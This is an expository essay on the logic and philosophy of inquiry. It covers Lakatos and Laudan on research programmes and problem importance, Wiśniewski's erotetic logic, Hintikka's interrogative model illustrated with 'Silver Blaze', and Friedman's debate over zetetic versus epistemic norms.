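Nobody had to intend the conflict between the third law and a motionless sun, which holds for anyone who accepts the law. But Lakatos himself says the hard core is safe from refutation only because people have decided to protect it. Someone who had not made that decision could have treated the conflict as a reason to doubt the third law. The plan also leaves some choices open. Newton could have seen from the start both that the sun must move and that the planets can't be points. He seems to have dealt with the moving sun first because it was easier.

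### Wise after the event

A critic may say that Lakatos found the plan only by looking back. Once a series of models has succeeded, it is easy to write a plan that connects them. If Newton had treated the sun and planets as balls instead of points before he let the sun move, a historian could have written a plan for that order too. Paul Feyerabend made a related complaint about Lakatos's standards for judging programmes. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its changes predicted new facts and some of the predictions came true, and degenerating if its members changed it only to fit facts that others had found. But a degenerating programme may recover, so Feyerabend saw no point at which the standards would require anyone to leave it.

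Lakatos accepted much of this. He said that people can be wise only after the event, and that he was offering a way to appraise programmes rather than instructions for scientists. In his view, it can be rational to stay with a programme that is doing badly, provided one is honest about the risk. He conceded less about Newton. He thought most of the later puzzles were foreseeable when Newton drew up the first model, and that Newton must have known it was false.

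That reply works for the moving sun, because the third law was already written down. It works less well for research whose core is still taking shape, and Lakatos admitted that hard cores develop slowly, by trial and error. In those cases, the person choosing the next problem must rely on the kind of guess Popper described about what will be fruitful. A historian's ability to appraise a programme fifty years later doesn't explain how anyone chose well at the time.

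### What gives a problem its weight

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the American philosopher Larry Laudan measures scientific progress by how well theories solve problems. He rates a theory by the number and importance of the empirical problems it solves, minus the number and importance of its anomalies and conceptual problems. Conceptual problems can arise even when no observation conflicts with the theory. Diller's list of ways to criticise a theory, which draws partly on Laudan, includes asking whether it conflicts with another well-established theory, the methods of its own field or the dominant view of the world. Leibniz made this kind of criticism when he complained that Newton's planets attract one another across empty space.

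Laudan does not require the solutions to be true, or even the problems to be about anything real. Some medieval philosophers believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds, and developed theories to explain why. Laudan counts this as a genuine empirical problem, because somebody only has to believe the thing happens. The question "why does goat's blood split diamonds?" has a false presupposition and so no true direct answer, but people could still work on it. Popper's third world also includes false theories and the problems they raise, but Laudan's problems, unlike Popper's, exist only if someone takes them to be problems.

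His account depends on the importance of problems as well as their number, so he has to explain what makes one problem more important than another. He sets aside the pressures of money and politics and looks for reasons internal to science. A problem becomes more important when a theory in the field solves it, because rival theories must then solve it too. It is also more important if it is more general than another, or if scientists come to treat it as a model for the rest of their subject. It becomes less important if they stop believing that the thing to be explained happens.

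Mercury's orbit fits this pattern. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier reported that the planet's closest point to the sun was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. He proposed an unseen planet to explain the shift, an approach that had worked for Uranus, but no one could confirm that the planet existed. Most astronomers tolerated the discrepancy for decades. When Einstein accounted for it in 1915, it became serious evidence against Newton's theory, although Mercury's motion had not changed and nobody had decided to make the problem more important.

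Yet if solved problems gain weight because someone has solved them, a field can improve its score by concentrating on whatever it is good at. Astrologers could give great weight to matching temperaments with birth signs. Laudan can reply that their theories have conceptual problems because they conflict with so much else that people have good reason to accept, but those conflicts need weights as well. He also has to count problems, and it isn't obvious whether the fall of an apple and the fall of a pear are one problem or two.

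Weights help a scientist choose among problems she already has. They don't explain how a new question arises from things she already accepts, as the question of how the sun moves arose from Newton's third law. Some logicians have tried to write down rules for how questions arise in this way.

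## Can questions be derived from what is already known?

Plato's *Meno* contains an argument that such rules would be useless, because nobody can inquire into anything. Meno and Socrates have failed to say what virtue is, and Socrates suggests that they keep looking. Meno asks how he can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma. People can't inquire into what they know, because they already know it, or into what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

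Socrates replies that the soul learned everything before birth and that inquiry is a kind of remembering. To show this, he draws a square with sides two feet long and asks a slave boy who has never studied geometry how long the sides must be to double the area. The boy says four feet, but sees that this gives sixteen square feet instead of eight. He tries three feet, which gives nine. After more questions from Socrates, he sees that the side he wants is the diagonal of the first square.

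Few people now believe the story about the soul, but the dilemma can be answered more simply, because it wrongly treats knowledge as all or nothing. The boy didn't know the answer, but he knew what sort of thing would be an answer and how to test one. Similarly, a detective who knows only that A, B or C took a necklace knows enough to ask which of them did it.

The Polish logician Andrzej Wiśniewski has built a theory on this kind of partial knowledge, which he calls *inferential erotetic logic* ("erotetic" means "concerning questions"). Wiśniewski (2001) explains in *Questions and Inferences* that people often arrive at a question much as they do at a conclusion, by starting from premises. He sets out to say when such a step is valid.

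### From statements to questions

An ordinary inference is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Questions are neither true nor false, so Wiśniewski uses their direct answers instead. He calls a question *sound* if at least one of its direct answers is true. A set of premises *evokes* a question if and only if

1. whenever all the premises are true, at least one direct answer to the question is true, and
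2. no single direct answer follows from the premises.

The detective's premise is "A or B or C did it", and her question is "Which of them did it?" The direct answers are "A did it", "B did it" and "C did it". The premise evokes the question because, if the premise is true, one of these answers must be true, but the premise doesn't entail any particular one.

The second condition excludes questions that the premises already settle. Wiśniewski's example is someone who accepts that Andrew is rich, and that if he is rich he is happy, and then asks whether Andrew is happy. But the condition also excludes some questions that people have good reason to ask. If a proof of Goldbach's conjecture from the axioms of arithmetic exists, then the axioms entail the conjecture, so they do not evoke the question of whether it is true, even if nobody ever finds the proof. Plato's example has the same difficulty,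 since Socrates wants to show that the boy can work out the answer from what he already accepts. Wiśniewski allows for non-classical notions of entailment, and a weaker one would let some of these questions back in. With classical entailment, though, evocation covers people who lack information but not those who haven't worked out what follows from the information they have.

The theory may not help with Meno's original question either. Wiśniewski requires every question to have a definite set of direct answers, and he grants that some ordinary questions, such as "why" and "how" questions, may not have one. "What is virtue?" seems to lack one too. Meno could not have listed the possible answers, which was a large part of his difficulty.

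### From one question to another

The detective can't find out who took the necklace just by asking herself. Suppose she learns that A did it if and only if the culprit is left-handed. She will now want to know whether the culprit is left-handed, and she has derived this second question from the first one together with what she knows. Wiśniewski calls the relation *erotetic implication*. A first question, together with some premises, implies a second question if and only if

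1. each direct answer to the first question, together with the premises, guarantees that some direct answer to the second is true, and
2. each direct answer to the second question, together with the premises, guarantees that a true answer to the first lies within some smaller set of its direct answers.

The smaller set must contain at least one answer and leave out at least one.

The first condition holds because the culprit is either left-handed or not. For the second condition, she has to check both replies. If the culprit is left-handed, A did it, which leaves one of the three possible answers. If he isn't, A didn't do it, and since A, B or C did, the remaining answers are "B did it" and "C did it". Each reply rules out at least one answer, so the implication holds.

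She needs the premise "A or B or C did it" for the second reply. Without it, learning that the culprit is right-handed would rule out A but would not guarantee that B or C was guilty, because the thief might have been somebody else. In *Varieties of Erotetic Implication* (2012), a set of lecture slides, Wiśniewski draws this distinction between eliminating an answer and narrowing down the answers, and his definition requires narrowing down.

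The first condition matters more in another of Wiśniewski's examples. Andrew left for Paris, London or Moscow, and someone wants to know which. The question "Did he leave in the morning or in the evening?" might have no true direct answer, since he could have left at noon. It becomes a legitimate question once she knows that all departures for these cities are in the morning or the evening. If she also knows that the morning ones go to Paris or London and the evening ones to Moscow, either reply will narrow down the destination.

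Wiśniewski says that erotetic implication has a "teleological feature", because each answer to the second question has to be useful for answering the first. But it has a goal only in a thin sense, since it depends entirely on what entails what and would hold even if nobody cared about the necklace.

### A tree of questions

By chaining such steps together, the detective can plan her whole investigation before she has any answers. Wiśniewski calls a plan of this kind an *erotetic search scenario*, and describes it in *Erotetic Search Scenarios, Problem-Solving, and Deduction* (2004). Hers looks like this:

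- Which of them did it: A, B or C?
  - Is the culprit left-handed?
    - Yes: A did it.
    - No: B or C did it. Which of the two? Did B do it?
      - Yes: B did it.
      - No: C did it.

The tree branches wherever she asks a question, with one branch for each direct answer, so she is prepared for any reply. Every branch ends in a direct answer to the main question. She never has to ask anyone "Which of the two?", because that question is only a step towards "Did B do it?".

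She could also have asked first whether B did it, and then asked about left-handedness only if the answer was no. That tree also meets the definition. The first tree is probably quicker if A is the chief suspect, but neither tree contains probabilities. In the logic, "Did A do it?" and "Is the culprit left-handed?" are also equally good opening questions, since with her premises each answer to one settles the other. She prefers the question about left-handedness because she can examine a smudged signature, whereas A will deny everything.

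### Too many questions

The detective's premise evokes a great many questions besides the one she wants. It evokes "Is it the case that *s*?" for every statement *s* that it leaves undecided, meaning that neither *s* nor not-*s* follows from it. The question's two direct answers are *s* and not-*s*. In classical logic one of these must be true, whatever the premise is, so the first condition for evocation holds. The second condition holds because neither answer follows from the premise.

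It follows that "A or B or C did it" evokes the question of whether the number of grains of sand on Brighton beach is even, and the same question about every other beach, and so on without end. Evocation either holds or doesn't, so the statement evokes these questions no less strongly than "Which of them did it?" The detective therefore can't use evocation alone to choose which question to ask.

Wiśniewski defines a stricter relation called *generation*. Premises generate a question if they evoke it and logic alone does not guarantee that it has a true direct answer. This rules out the question about the sand, because every yes-no question has that guarantee. But De Clercq and Verhoeven (2004), in *Sieving Out Relevant and Efficient Questions*, show that generation is both too strict and too lax. It also rules out "Did A do it?", which the detective may well want to ask. And it allows "Did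 A do it, or B, or C, or is the number of grains even?", because the detective's premise guarantees that one of those four answers is true and logic alone doesn't.

To solve this problem, De Clercq and Verhoeven change the logic that determines what follows from the premises. In classical logic, anyone who accepts "A or B or C did it" may add "or the number of grains is even", which produces the irrelevant fourth answer. In their logic, an "or" statement does not follow if a shorter version of it already does. They also exclude questions that ask for something already known. If the detective knows that the safe was open, she shouldn't ask "Did A do it with the safe open, or B with the safe open, or C with the safe open?".

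The plain question about the sand passes both filters, and De Clercq and Verhoeven propose further restrictions to deal with such questions. These restrictions can only ensure that a question is relevant to the premises, and people know about many things at once. Suppose the detective also knows that one of two buses was late this morning. "Which bus was late?" concerns only things mentioned in her premises and asks for nothing she already knows, so it passes the filters just as well as "Which of them did it?".

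De Clercq and Verhoeven defend the filters on practical grounds. Answering questions takes time, effort and money that could have gone to better questions. If it didn't, they say, we would hardly need a logic of questions, because we could simply ask for every true statement up to some enormous length. They think nobody would seriously ask for that, except perhaps if they met an angel.

### When the premises conflict

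With contradictory premises, classical logic gives too few questions. Everything follows from a contradiction, including every direct answer to every question, so the second condition for evocation always fails. Meheus (1999) points out in *Erotetic Arguments from Inconsistent Premises* that contradictory premises therefore evoke no questions. This is a serious gap, because many questions start from a conflict, as with the two letters that put one merchant in both Lisbon and Hamburg on the same day.

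Wiśniewski suggested that people whose premises contradict each other set some aside and derive questions from the rest. Meheus objects that they often don't know which to set aside, and that with a scientific theory it can take years to find out. She uses *adaptive* logics, which treat the doubtful premises as possibly true and then keep as much of their content as the contradiction allows.

She offers three such logics, and they can differ on which questions arise. Suppose the historian is sure only that the merchant was not in both cities. On the most cautious logic, both letters are unreliable and he may have been in neither city, so "Was he in Lisbon or in Hamburg?" does not arise. Another logic assumes as few errors as possible, so one of the letters is right and the question arises. From either answer, the historian could also tell which letter to reject. Meheus calls this *strong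 evocation*.

Meheus's method needs two lists of premises, those accepted as true and those treated as merely possible, and what goes on each list may depend on reasons outside logic. If the historian trusts the Lisbon archive and puts its letter on the first list, the question no longer arises, because the answer is then Lisbon.

### Starting from a main question

The obvious way to rule out the question about the sand is to require that every new question help with one the inquirer already has. Erotetic implication seems to impose this requirement, but it doesn't rule the question out, because the detective can still reach it from "Which of them did it?" and her two premises in two steps, though not in one.

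The reason is easier to see in a different example, where a match will go ahead if and only if the pitch is dry and the referee has arrived. "Is the pitch dry?" is sensible to ask, but "Will the match go ahead?" doesn't imply it, because the reply "yes" would leave both answers about the match open. In a case of the same form, Wiśniewski adds an intermediate question. Here it would be "Is the pitch dry, and has the referee arrived?", which has four direct answers. The question about the match implies this one, since each of the four answers settles whether the match will go ahead. The four-answer question in turn implies "Is the pitch dry?", since either reply cuts the four answers to two.

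The same move works with any subject. "Will the match go ahead?" implies "Will the match go ahead, and is the number of grains of sand even?", because each of the four answers to the longer question settles the shorter one. The longer question in turn implies "Is the number of grains of sand even?", because either answer to it rules out two of those four. An erotetic search scenario requires only that each new question be implied by some earlier one, so the definition allows someone who wants to know whether the match will go ahead to count grains of sand before she checks the pitch.

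Whitcomb and Millson (2024), in *Inquiring Attitudes and Erotetic Logic*, arrive at the sand example in a similar way, through the question "What are all the facts?". They ask when people *ought* to wonder about something. Their character Authades wonders who wrote the *Republic* and knows that its author also wrote the *Meno*, but he refuses to wonder who wrote the *Meno*. They think this is irrational. One explanation is that anyone who wonders about a question should also wonder about every question it implies. But then someone who wonders whether it is raining must either stop or start wondering about the sand as well.

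Whitcomb and Millson suggest a stricter relation, in which each answer to the new question must completely answer the old one. This allows padded questions such as "Who wrote the *Meno*, and what is the 104th digit in the phone book?", so they also require that no less demanding question would meet the condition. The revised relation still counts Authades as irrational and excludes most padded questions. But it also excludes "Is the culprit left-handed?", because the answer "no" leaves both B and C as possible culprits. This is a serious drawback for a theory of how people investigate, since most useful questions bring an inquirer only part of the way to an answer. Whitcomb and Millson acknowledge that their stricter norms cover fewer cases, and leave open whether a better version exists.

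Even a perfect method for deriving questions would need a main question to start from. Wiśniewski describes the derivations in a search scenario as "goal-directed", and the goal is a direct answer to a question that he assumes at the outset. Jaakko Hintikka, a Finnish logician who modelled inquiry as a game, also assumes an initial question. In *On the Logic and Pragmatics of the Process of Explanation*, Batens and Meheus derive questions that would help to check a possible explanation, but someone must first choose what to explain.

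The premise "A or B or C did it" evokes the detective's main question, but it also evokes the question about the sand, so deriving her main question from it doesn't explain why she took up that question and not the other. If she derived it from a larger question, such as whom to charge, the same problem arises for the larger question. Eventually she reaches a question that she took up because the owner of the necklace rang the police and it is her job to find out. Her tree would be the same if she hoped that A was innocent, so building it requires an aim but no preference about who did it.

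The tree also doesn't show which branch is worth pursuing first. She could rank questions by how much information she can expect from the answers, which requires probabilities. Hintikka treated the choice as a matter of strategy, like choosing a move in chess.

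## Is questioning nature a game of strategy?

Hintikka's comparison with chess belongs to his *interrogative model of inquiry*, a theory he developed from the 1980s onwards. In *The Logic of Epistemology and the Epistemology of Logic*, Hintikka (1989) names Plato, Francis Bacon and Immanuel Kant among those who had the underlying idea before him. Bacon wanted scientists to put "nature to the question" by experiment instead of consulting the books of philosophers. Kant wrote in 1787 that a scientist should approach nature like a judge who makes witnesses answer his questions, not like a pupil who listens to whatever the teacher chooses to say. One of Kant's examples was Galileo, who decided how heavy his balls should be before rolling them down a slope. Hintikka thought his advantage over these predecessors was an exact account of what counts as an answer, which would let him study questioning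 the way logicians study proofs.

### How the game goes

The game has a player, the Inquirer, and a source of answers, Nature. The Inquirer starts with premises T and tries to prove a conclusion C. In another version, which Hintikka (1987) calls "Shakespearean" in *The Fallacy of Fallacies*, she tries to settle whether C or not-C is true. She can make a deductive move, drawing a logical consequence from what she already has, or an interrogative move, asking Nature a question and adding any answer to her premises. "Nature" covers every source of information, including experiments, witnesses, medical handbooks and the Inquirer's own memory.

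The inquirer may ask a question only once she has established its presupposition. Before asking who robbed the bank, she must have established that somebody did. Unlike Wiśniewski's erotetic implication, this rule doesn't require the new question to help with an old one. An answer must also give her the knowledge she asked for. "The richest man in town" isn't enough if she doesn't know who that is. Finally, she can't ask Nature whether C, the conclusion she is trying to prove, is true, or the game would be over in one move. Hintikka argues that Aristotle originally used "begging the question" to mean asking for the conclusion directly.

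### The dog in the night

Hintikka's favourite example was "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story from 1892. A racehorse disappears from its stable one night, and searchers find its trainer, John Straker, dead on the moor. Earlier that evening a stranger called Fitzroy Simpson had come to the stable for racing tips, and a stable boy had set the dog on him. Inspector Gregory arrests Simpson.

Genot and Gulz (2016), in *The Interrogative Model of Inquiry and Inquiry Learning*, reconstruct Holmes's reasoning in the terms of the model. With the steps spelled out a little further, it goes like this:

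1. **Premise.** Somebody took the horse during the night. This entitles Holmes to ask who it was, but nobody can tell him.
2. **Deduction.** The boy set a dog on Simpson, so there was a dog in the stable.
3. **Question.** Did the dog bark at the thief? This presupposes only that it did or it didn't. Gregory supplies the answer himself, by remarking that the dog did nothing.
4. **Deduction.** Holmes assumes that watchdogs bark at strangers but not at people they know well. So the dog knew the thief, and the thief wasn't Simpson.
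5. **Question.** Whom did the dog know well? It knew the three stable lads and Straker.
6. **Question.** Could one of the lads have done it? No, because someone had drugged one of them and the other two were asleep in the loft.
7. **Deduction.** Straker took the horse.

Holmes had set out to discover who stole the horse and killed its trainer, Straker. That question presupposes that one person did both, which now looks false, so he has to split it in two. In fact, Straker led the horse onto the moor himself to lame it before a race, and it killed him with a kick to the head. The model allows for such corrections by letting the Inquirer "bracket" a premise, which means she stops using it and anything that depends on it.

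The proof has gaps. Straker's wife and their maid presumably knew the dog too, so the list in step 5 is too short. Conan Doyle narrows it with another clue. The drug was in a curry, which hid the taste, and only Straker or his wife could have chosen curry that night. More seriously, whoever drugged the boy could also have drugged the dog. *Sherlock Holmes on reasoning*, a rival account, holds that Holmes eliminates hypotheses by weighing probabilities, which seems closer to what the silent dog can support. Hintikka's reading works only if Holmes can treat his premises and every answer as true until something contradicts them, a condition Hintikka calls *pure discovery*.

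### Legal moves and good moves

Gregory breaks none of the rules. He asks whether Simpson had a motive, an opportunity and a weapon, and whether anything places him at the scene. Simpson had gambling debts, had visited the stable and owned a weighted stick, and his scarf turned up near the body. As Genot and Gulz point out, an inspector could ask these questions about any suspect in any murder, much as the parking clerk goes through his checklist. A murderer normally has a motive, an opportunity and a weapon, but an innocent person can have all three, so the answers to Gregory's questions can make Simpson's guilt more likely but can't establish it.

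Hintikka separates *definitory rules*, which determine which moves are allowed and what counts as winning, from *strategic rules*, which concern how to play well. In *An Interview with Jaakko Hintikka* he explains the difference with chess. The definitory rules allow a player to give away her queen for nothing, and someone who knew only those rules would have no reason not to.

Hintikka thinks that many of Aristotle's fallacies were originally mistakes in questioning games, and some of them illustrate the difference between breaking a definitory rule and having a bad strategy. If something is partly good and partly bad, a questioner who asks "Is the whole good or bad?" breaks a definitory rule, because she hasn't established that it must be one or the other. A questioner whose questions keep leading her back to where she started, which Aristotle called babbling, has a bad strategy but breaks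 no rule.

### What the theorems prove

In the 1990s, Hintikka, Ilpo Halonen and Arto Mutanen proved several theorems about the model. Roughly, one is that the Inquirer can establish C by asking questions only if C follows from T with a finite number of Nature's answers added as premises.

The *yes-no theorem* states that the Inquirer can establish with yes-no questions alone anything she can establish with questions of any kind. To prove this, suppose she asks "Who took the horse?" and the answer is "Straker". She could have asked "Did Straker take the horse?", received the answer "yes", and carried on as before. The presupposition of the new question, that he did or he didn't, is true by logic.

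The theorem assumes that the inquirer may ask any yes-no question and that Nature will answer the substitutes. It also relies on hindsight. Someone who wants a friend's seven-digit phone number can replace "What's your number?" with "Is it 555 0142?", provided she already knows the number. If she doesn't, she may need two dozen yes-no questions, even if she chooses them well.

According to the *strategy theorem*, the best premise to base the next question on is also the best premise to use in the next deductive step. A logician who knows only that somebody took the horse can call him X and reason about X, whereas an Inquirer can ask who it was. If they know that A or B did it, the logician has to work through both cases, while the Inquirer can ask which of them it was and forget about the other. An answer therefore saves her from carrying an unknown or an extra case through the rest of her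 reasoning, and efficient proofs also keep unknowns and cases to a minimum. Hintikka concluded that Holmes was right to call his method deduction, and that people who are good at finding proofs should be good at finding questions.

This theorem too holds only if the question has an available answer, the answers are true, and there is no limit on their logical complexity, so that an answer can be a general law as well as a particular fact. A doctor who can look up laws in a handbook comes closer to meeting the last condition than a physicist who only reads instruments. The theorem also doesn't account for the time and effort needed to answer a question, although one experiment may take an afternoon and another ten years.

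Even when the conditions hold, the theorem doesn't provide a method for choosing the best move. If C follows from the premises, a computer that lists every possible proof in order of length will eventually reach the shortest one. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for all premises and conclusions in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not"), whether the conclusion follows. When it doesn't, the search may never end, and there is no general way to distinguish a search that will never succeed from one that needs more time. A rule that always picked the best move would have to make this distinction, because an Inquirer whose premises are insufficient should stop deducing and ask something. She also can't search for the shortest proof from T and Nature's answers before she has those answers.

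### From "why" to "which"

Scientists often ask why something happens, and the model seems poorly suited to such questions. Anyone who asks who shot Nikolai Bobrikov, the Russian governor-general of Finland, knows that the answer will be a person, but someone who asks why species change may not know what sort of thing would be an answer. Matti Sintonen, a Finnish philosopher of science, discusses the objection that nature doesn't understand why-questions. He accepts in *In Search of Explanations* (1993) that an inquirer can't put them to nature directly, but thinks she can divide them into which-questions and then into yes-no questions that observation or experiment can answer. She is looking for facts and laws that, together with what she already knows, entail the thing she wants to explain.

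One of his examples is Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin. Wallace had read Malthus on how famine and disease limit human populations, and he wondered why some animals die while others live. He divided this question into smaller ones: which animals survive disease, which escape their enemies and which get through a famine. A naturalist can check whether the swiftest animals escape more often, and Wallace could work back from such answers to the origin of species. Darwin similarly tested whether seeds could survive a long journey in cold water.

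The model rules out explaining a fact by itself, because the Inquirer already has that fact among her premises and would be begging the question. But Sintonen concedes that the model still allows some arguments that don't explain their conclusions. The height of a flagpole follows from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, yet the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Bas van Fraassen would let the asker's interests determine what counts as an answer, whereas Sintonen worries that explaining becomes too easy if it depends only on the people talking.

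The model also doesn't explain why Wallace thought of Malthus, which is the hardest step in his story. Once he was thinking about Malthus, the smaller questions followed fairly naturally. Wallace published the story in 1905, nearly half a century after the event, and Sintonen acknowledges that he had probably tidied it.

### What Gregory didn't ask

The strategy theorem leaves a similar gap in "Silver Blaze". It covers questions whose presuppositions the Inquirer has to derive from her premises, but the question about the dog, like every yes-no question, needs no such derivation. Genot and Gulz conclude that the theorem fits Holmes's reasoning only in a trivial way. It can't explain how he came to ask about the dog, the move that solves the case.

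They describe what Holmes had and Gregory lacked using Hintikka's term *range of attention*, the yes-no questions an inquirer is considering at a given moment. Gregory knew, and even said, that there was a dog and that it had been quiet, but the question had never occurred to him. An inquirer with unlimited attention could consider every question at once, but real inquirers have limits. Hintikka and his wife, the philosopher Merrill Hintikka, had built such limits into an early version of the model in 1983. It penalized the Inquirer for each deductive step that introduced an unknown individual, since she would have to keep track of it. The later theorems left these penalties out.

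A computer could widen an inquirer's range of questions by combining the statements in her premises in every possible way and turning each combination into a yes-no question. It might eventually reach a useful question, after a great many useless ones. Genot and Gulz think that when people start out knowing little, success depends on ingenuity and luck as well as deductive skill. Adding more people can help, as when Holmes draws Gregory's attention to the dog, but they don't think it guarantees a better range of questions. A teacher can make sure pupils reach the answer by directing their attention, as Socrates did with the slave boy, but the pupils then learn less about finding questions for themselves.

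### A game without an opponent

Nature has no goals, unlike a chess opponent, who is trying to win. In *An Inquisitive Formalization of Interrogative Inquiry*, Hamami uses "game" when the answerer can choose between answers and "protocol" when the answerer's information determines the answer. By this standard, reading a thermometer is part of a protocol. *On the Logic of Interrogative Inquiry* (1988) lets Nature give a false answer when no true one is available, but giving a false answer doesn't require a choice, since a broken thermometer can do it too.

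Holmes deals with both kinds of source. He suspects that Straker bought an expensive dress for a mistress. Straker's widow might want to hide something, so Holmes pretends to remember meeting her at a garden party in that dress, and she tells him she never owned such a dress. He also suspects that Straker practised laming animals on the sheep, whose condition does not depend on Holmes's questions. He simply asks the lad who looks after them whether anything is wrong, and learns that three have gone lame.

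Questioning nature is therefore a game in roughly the sense that the card game patience is, with one player, some cards face down, and some ways of playing better than others. In a note to *What is the Logic of Experimental Inquiry?*, Hintikka says he uses game theory because it is the most important tool for studying strategy, and he wants to study strategies of research as well as single inferences. That is a good reason to talk about strategy even when there is no opponent.

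The model keeps the world fixed while the Inquirer asks questions, so she can't make C true, even if she seems to want it to be true when she is trying to prove it. For example, she can ask whether the back door was locked, but she can't lock it herself. In the "C or not-C" version she succeeds whichever is true, so she needs no more of a preference about how things turn out than the detective in the necklace case did.

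Her aim also comes from outside, as the detective's did. Hintikka describes C as "predetermined", and Mutanen, in *Formal Methodology*, says that methodology is not concerned with the choice of goal. Holmes's change of question shows that an inquirer may have to revise her aim. The model explains how Holmes conducts his inquiry and partly how he corrects it, but not why he took it up.

### Foreseeing the answers

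Hintikka was only partly right when he wrote, in a discussion of Peirce, that there is little strategic difference between choosing a question and guessing its answer. To see that it was worth asking whether the dog had barked, Holmes only had to work out what would follow from each answer. If it had barked, the thief was probably a stranger, and if it hadn't, the thief was probably someone it knew. But Holmes needed some idea of the answer before asking whether any of the sheep had been lame, because that question was worth asking only if there was a fair chance of a "yes". If none had been lame, he would have learned little, since Straker could have practised somewhere else or not at all.

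Good questioners therefore need some of the same skill as good answerers. They must be able to say what would be true if the dog had barked, and sometimes how likely it is that a sheep is lame. But someone can have that skill and still not ask. Gregory could have said that watchdogs bark at strangers, that there was a watchdog in the stable and that it had made no noise. These beliefs were all true and he had good evidence for them, so if he went wrong about the dog, his mistake was not asking.

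## Do norms of asking differ from norms of believing?

Gregory's failure to ask about the dog is hard to criticise by the *epistemic norms* that theorists of knowledge usually discuss. These norms concern what to believe on the evidence one has, not what to ask. To find fault with him, a critic needs a *zetetic norm*, a norm for conducting inquiry. Some philosophers now think that the two kinds of norm are one. In *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, Falbo (2023) uses "zetetic turn" for the view that all epistemic norms derive from considerations about inquiry. On this view, people should believe what their evidence supports because doing so helps them to answer their questions. Friedman, who invented the case of Chip and his implant, has argued for the view, and Falbo argues against it.

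### Wondering about what one already believes

Under one of Friedman's zetetic norms, as Whitcomb and Millson quote it, a person ought not to have an interrogative attitude, such as wondering, towards a question while believing a complete answer to it. Someone who believes that Plato wrote the *Republic* shouldn't also wonder who wrote it. Whitcomb and Millson read the norm as prohibiting only the combination, so she can comply by either ceasing to wonder or giving up her belief.

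Friedman (2024), in *inquiry in epistemology*, describes three versions of the fictional detective Inspector Morse. In each, someone has shot a doctor, and Morse goes to the scene, questions witnesses and follows the trail to an Oxford college. The first Morse has no idea who did it. The second shot her himself and is only pretending to investigate. The third is innocent, but an old enemy has planted false memories that convince him he did it. All three behave alike, yet Friedman thinks only the first is inquiring, because only he wonders who killed the doctor. The third Morse matters most for Friedman's norm, because his belief is false but still leaves him with nothing to wonder about.

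Whitcomb and Millson use Wiśniewski's relation of evocation to state a related norm, on which it is irrational to wonder about a question that one's knowledge doesn't evoke. The second Morse would break this norm if he wondered who killed the doctor, because he knows the answer. The third wouldn't, because his belief is false and so isn't knowledge. A person can also break the norm by wondering about a question without knowing that its presuppositions are true, such as wondering who stole a necklace that may only be lost. But norms of this sort can only forbid wondering, so they don't apply to Gregory's mistake, which was to wonder too little.

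The standard counterexample to Friedman's norm is double-checking. A woman goes to bed clearly remembering that she locked her back door, but gets up anyway and tries the handle. She seems to know that the door is locked while she is checking whether it is, and if there have been burglaries in the street, checking seems sensible. Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, credits Jessica Brown with pointing out in 2008 that people should often check things they know. He takes this as a serious objection to his own theory that what a person knows depends partly on her interests. The theory assumes that people can properly start an inquiry from whatever they know, but the woman isn't willing to start from the fact that the door is locked.

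A defender of the norm can reply that she stopped believing the door was locked when she got out of bed. With burglars in mind, she thinks only that it is very probably locked, and the norm allows her to wonder whether it is. This may be true of some people who double-check, but not of all. If her husband asked whether the door was locked, she could say "yes, I'm just making sure" without contradicting herself.

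Beddor's view that inquiry aims at the greatest epistemic value for one's credences handles her more easily. It is natural to measure that value by accuracy. Suppose she is 98 per cent confident that the door is locked. A common scoring rule penalises a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the door is locked and 0 if it isn't. By her own lights, the penalty she should expect is

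0.98 × (0.02)² + 0.02 × (0.98)² = 0.0196.

Trying the handle would bring this close to zero, so she can expect to gain something even if she already knows the answer. If inquiry aimed at knowledge, knowing the answer would mean she had already finished. Falbo says that only a credence of 1 has the maximum value on the version Beddor favours. Friedman's norm would then be right only about people who are completely certain.

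However, this aim doesn't tell the woman when to stop. If trying the handle once leaves her 99.99 per cent confident, she could still gain a little from trying it again. She goes back to bed because she is cold and wants to sleep. According to Palmira's *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, a person who has reason to distrust her own judgement may even have an epistemic duty to check again. Someone else might say that the woman should check only because a burglary would be expensive. The same disagreement about what makes a norm epistemic recurs throughout the debate over Friedman's best-known argument.

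### Counting the windows

Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, imagines that she works in the window business and needs to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has. She stands outside Grand Central Station and counts for an hour. During that hour she could learn many other things by watching the crowd or working out what time it is in Shanghai. If she passed someone walking a dog on her way there, she could also conclude that the person wasn't walking a peacock or a polar bear. She would have excellent evidence for all of these beliefs, but if she stopped to form enough of them, she would lose count.

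Friedman's *zetetic instrumental principle* is that anyone who wants to figure out the answer to a question ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out. She compares it with a traditional norm on which anyone with excellent evidence for something may form the belief that it is true. Together they lead to trouble:

1. Friedman wants to know the number of windows by the end of the day, and she can find out only if she keeps her mind on the count.
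2. By the instrumental principle, she ought to keep her mind on the count.
3. She can't do this while she is drawing conclusions about peacocks and polar bears.
4. If she ought to do something, she may not do anything that would prevent it.
5. So she may not draw those conclusions now.
6. But she has excellent evidence for them, so by the traditional norm she may.

She can comply with both norms by continuing to count, but one norm still permits an act that the other forbids. Many epistemologists also accept the stronger norm that people *ought* to believe what their evidence supports. If that norm holds too, she can't avoid doing something wrong, because she can't both count the windows and believe everything she has evidence for.

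The argument depends on human limits. Friedman grants that a creature with far greater powers might count the windows while taking in everything else. She also restricts the argument to urgent inquiries, because someone with a year to count the windows could watch the crowd today.

Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other only if "may" has the same sense in both. Friedman thinks it does, because people follow the instrumental principle to get knowledge, and she sees no reason why norms for handling evidence that happens to turn up should count as epistemic when norms for getting the evidence one needs don't. She considers weakening the principle so that it requires people either to take the means or to stop wanting the answer. But someone with excellent reason to want the answer can't avoid the conflict just by ceasing to want it, and the person in Friedman's example has such a reason because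 the count is part of her job.

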